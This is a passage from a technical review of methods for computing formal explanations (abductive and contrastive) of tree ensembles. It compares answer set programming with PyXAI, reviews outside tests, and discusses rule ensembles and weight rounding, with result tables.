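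Better hardware and newer solvers might raise these limits. RC2 relied on the SAT solvers Glucose 3 and MiniSat, which date from 2013 or earlier. Hu and colleagues used a much newer laptop than the dual-core one in the earlier tests, but they still used Glucose 3.

### Answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is another way to encode the problem. The user states facts and logical rules, and a solver searches for *answer sets*, which are the solutions. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* represents every node and leaf as a fact. A rule then links each node to the child that matches the outcome of the node's test.

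To find a CXp, the program chooses some tests to flip, follows the new paths, and requires enough trees to change their votes. A further instruction biases the solver toward leaving tests unflipped. Finding an AXp of a forest takes two steps and a second ASP solver, WASP, which extracts a minimal set of values that rules out every counterexample.

The experiments used 20 datasets with 100 test instances each and ran on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory. The paper reports how many searches finished within 100 seconds, but not how long each one took.

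| Task | PyXAI finished | ASP finished |
|---|---|---|
| One AXp of a forest | 100% | 57.7% |
| One majoritary reason | 100% | 98.7% |
| All majoritary reasons | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| One CXp of a forest | 60.8% | 100% |
| All CXps of a forest | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| One tree-specific explanation of boosted trees | 100% | 20.8% |

ASP succeeds most clearly at finding one CXp, but it and PyXAI may have solved different problems. According to Izza and colleagues, PyXAI searches for a smallest CXp, while the ASP program accepts any minimal one, which is easier to find. ASP does worst on tree-specific explanations. A simple pass of deletions finds one without any search, so using a general solver makes the task harder than necessary.

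The paper attributes the failures partly to *grounding*, the step before the search in which an ASP system replaces the variables in each rule with all the values they can take. The memory this needs can grow exponentially. Using two separate solvers for AXps adds further overhead.

The printed programs also treat thresholds of the same feature as independent. In the paper's example, a majoritary reason contains both x₁ ≤ 2 and x₁ ≤ 3, although the first implies the second. This may inflate the number of explanations found, which averaged more than 100,000 per instance on two datasets. ASP is thus convenient for trying out new kinds of explanation, but so far a poor choice for large ensembles.

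### Tests by outside groups

The ASP experiments are also the closest thing to an outside test of PyXAI, although the people who ran them were promoting a rival method. PyXAI found an AXp for every forest instance within 100 seconds. The datasets included *arcene* and *dexter*, whose original versions have 10,000 and 20,000 features. The experiments did not test whether the explanations were correct.

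Comparable outside tests of RFxpl and XReason are hard to find. Chagas and colleagues wrote their own arithmetic encoding of boosted trees, so other groups can reproduce that approach, but they published no running times. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the SAT encoding as scalable and the MaxSAT encoding as efficient, but they cite the developers' papers for this and add no measurements of these tools. The running times for both programs therefore come largely from tests on datasets and models that their developers chose.

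### Replacing the trees with rules

Hu and colleagues address the scaling problem by training a different kind of model, called a *rule ensemble*. It starts with a default score for each class. Each rule adds a positive or negative weight to one class's score when all the rule's conditions hold, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The training program, Boomer, builds the rules in sequence, much as XGBoost builds trees. The user sets the number of rules in advance, so longer rules don't multiply the size of the model as deeper trees can.

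The encoding needs one variable hᵣ for each rule r:

(all conditions of rule r) ↔ hᵣ

Rules with the same conditions share a variable. Since any number of rules can apply to the same input, the encoding has no constraint that selects exactly one leaf per tree.

Hu and colleagues compare the totals in two ways. The first reuses the MaxSAT objective. In the second, they give a SAT solver a pseudo-Boolean constraint for each rival. To keep each constraint small, they turn the weights into short whole numbers by rounding them to one or two decimals and multiplying by 10 or 100.

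In the paper's Iris example with one decimal, setosa starts at −0.3 and virginica at −0.4. Let h₁ mean that petal length is at most 2.45, which adds 0.4 to setosa, and h₄ that it is above 2.45, which subtracts 0.2. Let h₃ mean that petal width is above 1.75, in which case two rules add a total of 0.7 to virginica. Virginica catches up with setosa if

−0.4 + 0.7h₃ ≥ −0.3 + 0.4h₁ − 0.2h₄

Multiplying by ten and rearranging gives

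7h₃ − 4h₁ + 2h₄ ≥ 1

With petal length fixed at 1.4, h₁ is 1 and h₄ is 0, so the constraint holds whenever petal width is above 1.75. Petal length alone therefore does not guarantee setosa in the rule ensemble, contrary to what the paper states, and the AXp also needs petal width. The unrounded weights give the same result. The paper's printed constraints also mistakenly omit the constants that arise from negating variables, so they hold for every input.

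On 21 tabular datasets, the rule ensembles were smaller than the boosted trees and nearly as accurate.

| Model and method | Average rules or paths | Test accuracy | Average time (s) | Slowest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, MaxSAT | 400.9 | 93.3% | 0.72 | 13.58 |
| Rules, MaxSAT | 129.7 | 93.1% | 0.09 | 1.18 |
| Rules, two decimals, SAT | 129.7 | 93.0% | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Rules, one decimal, SAT | 129.7 | 92.3% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

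Hu and colleagues chose the smallest models that reached 95% accuracy on the test data, or the most accurate ones if none did. They reported accuracy on the same data, so the figures for both kinds of model are probably somewhat too high.

The digit experiments can separate the effect of rules from that of rounding. The table compares two models with nearly equal accuracy before rounding. Average times include only explanations that finished within two hours.

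| Model | Weights | Test accuracy | Finished out of 100 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 20 per class, depth 6 | full | 95.7% | 100 | 3,025 |
| Boosted trees, 20 per class, depth 6 | two decimals | 95.7% | 68 | 2,278 |
| Boosted trees, 20 per class, depth 6 | one decimal | 95.7% | 100 | 39 |
| Rules, 1,500 per class, up to 6 conditions | full | 95.6% | 100 | 4,262 |
| Rules, 1,500 per class, up to 6 conditions | two decimals | 95.6% | 100 | 568 |
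| Rules, 1,500 per class, up to 6 conditions | one decimal | 93.3% | 100 | 26 |

With unrounded weights, the rule ensemble took longer to explain than the trees. With weights rounded to two decimals, the rules were clearly faster to explain. At one decimal, the trees were almost as fast as the rules and kept their accuracy, while the rules lost more than two percentage points. Rounding the trees' weights was therefore the better choice for these digit models.

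Rounding changes the model too, though much less. Rounding to one decimal can move each leaf score by up to 0.05. With 20 trees per class, the difference between two classes' scores can shift by up to 40 × 0.05 = 2, so an explanation of the rounded model may fail on the original. The simplest remedy is to use the rounded model for predictions as well.

A rule ensemble departs further from the original because Boomer learns it from the data, without using the existing trees. Vidal and Ferry point out that models with nearly the same accuracy often rely on different features. If a bank's boosted model has rejected a loan applicant, the AXp of a new rule ensemble cannot explain that decision, even if the ensemble rejects the applicant too. The method suits an organization that has not yet chosen its model and is willing to use the rules to make its decisions.

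Vidal and Ferry describe *faithful pruning*, which shrinks an ensemble already in use without changing any of its predictions. The smaller ensemble computes the same function, so it has the same AXps and CXps as the original. Proving that two ensembles always agree is hard, but it has to be done only once per model.
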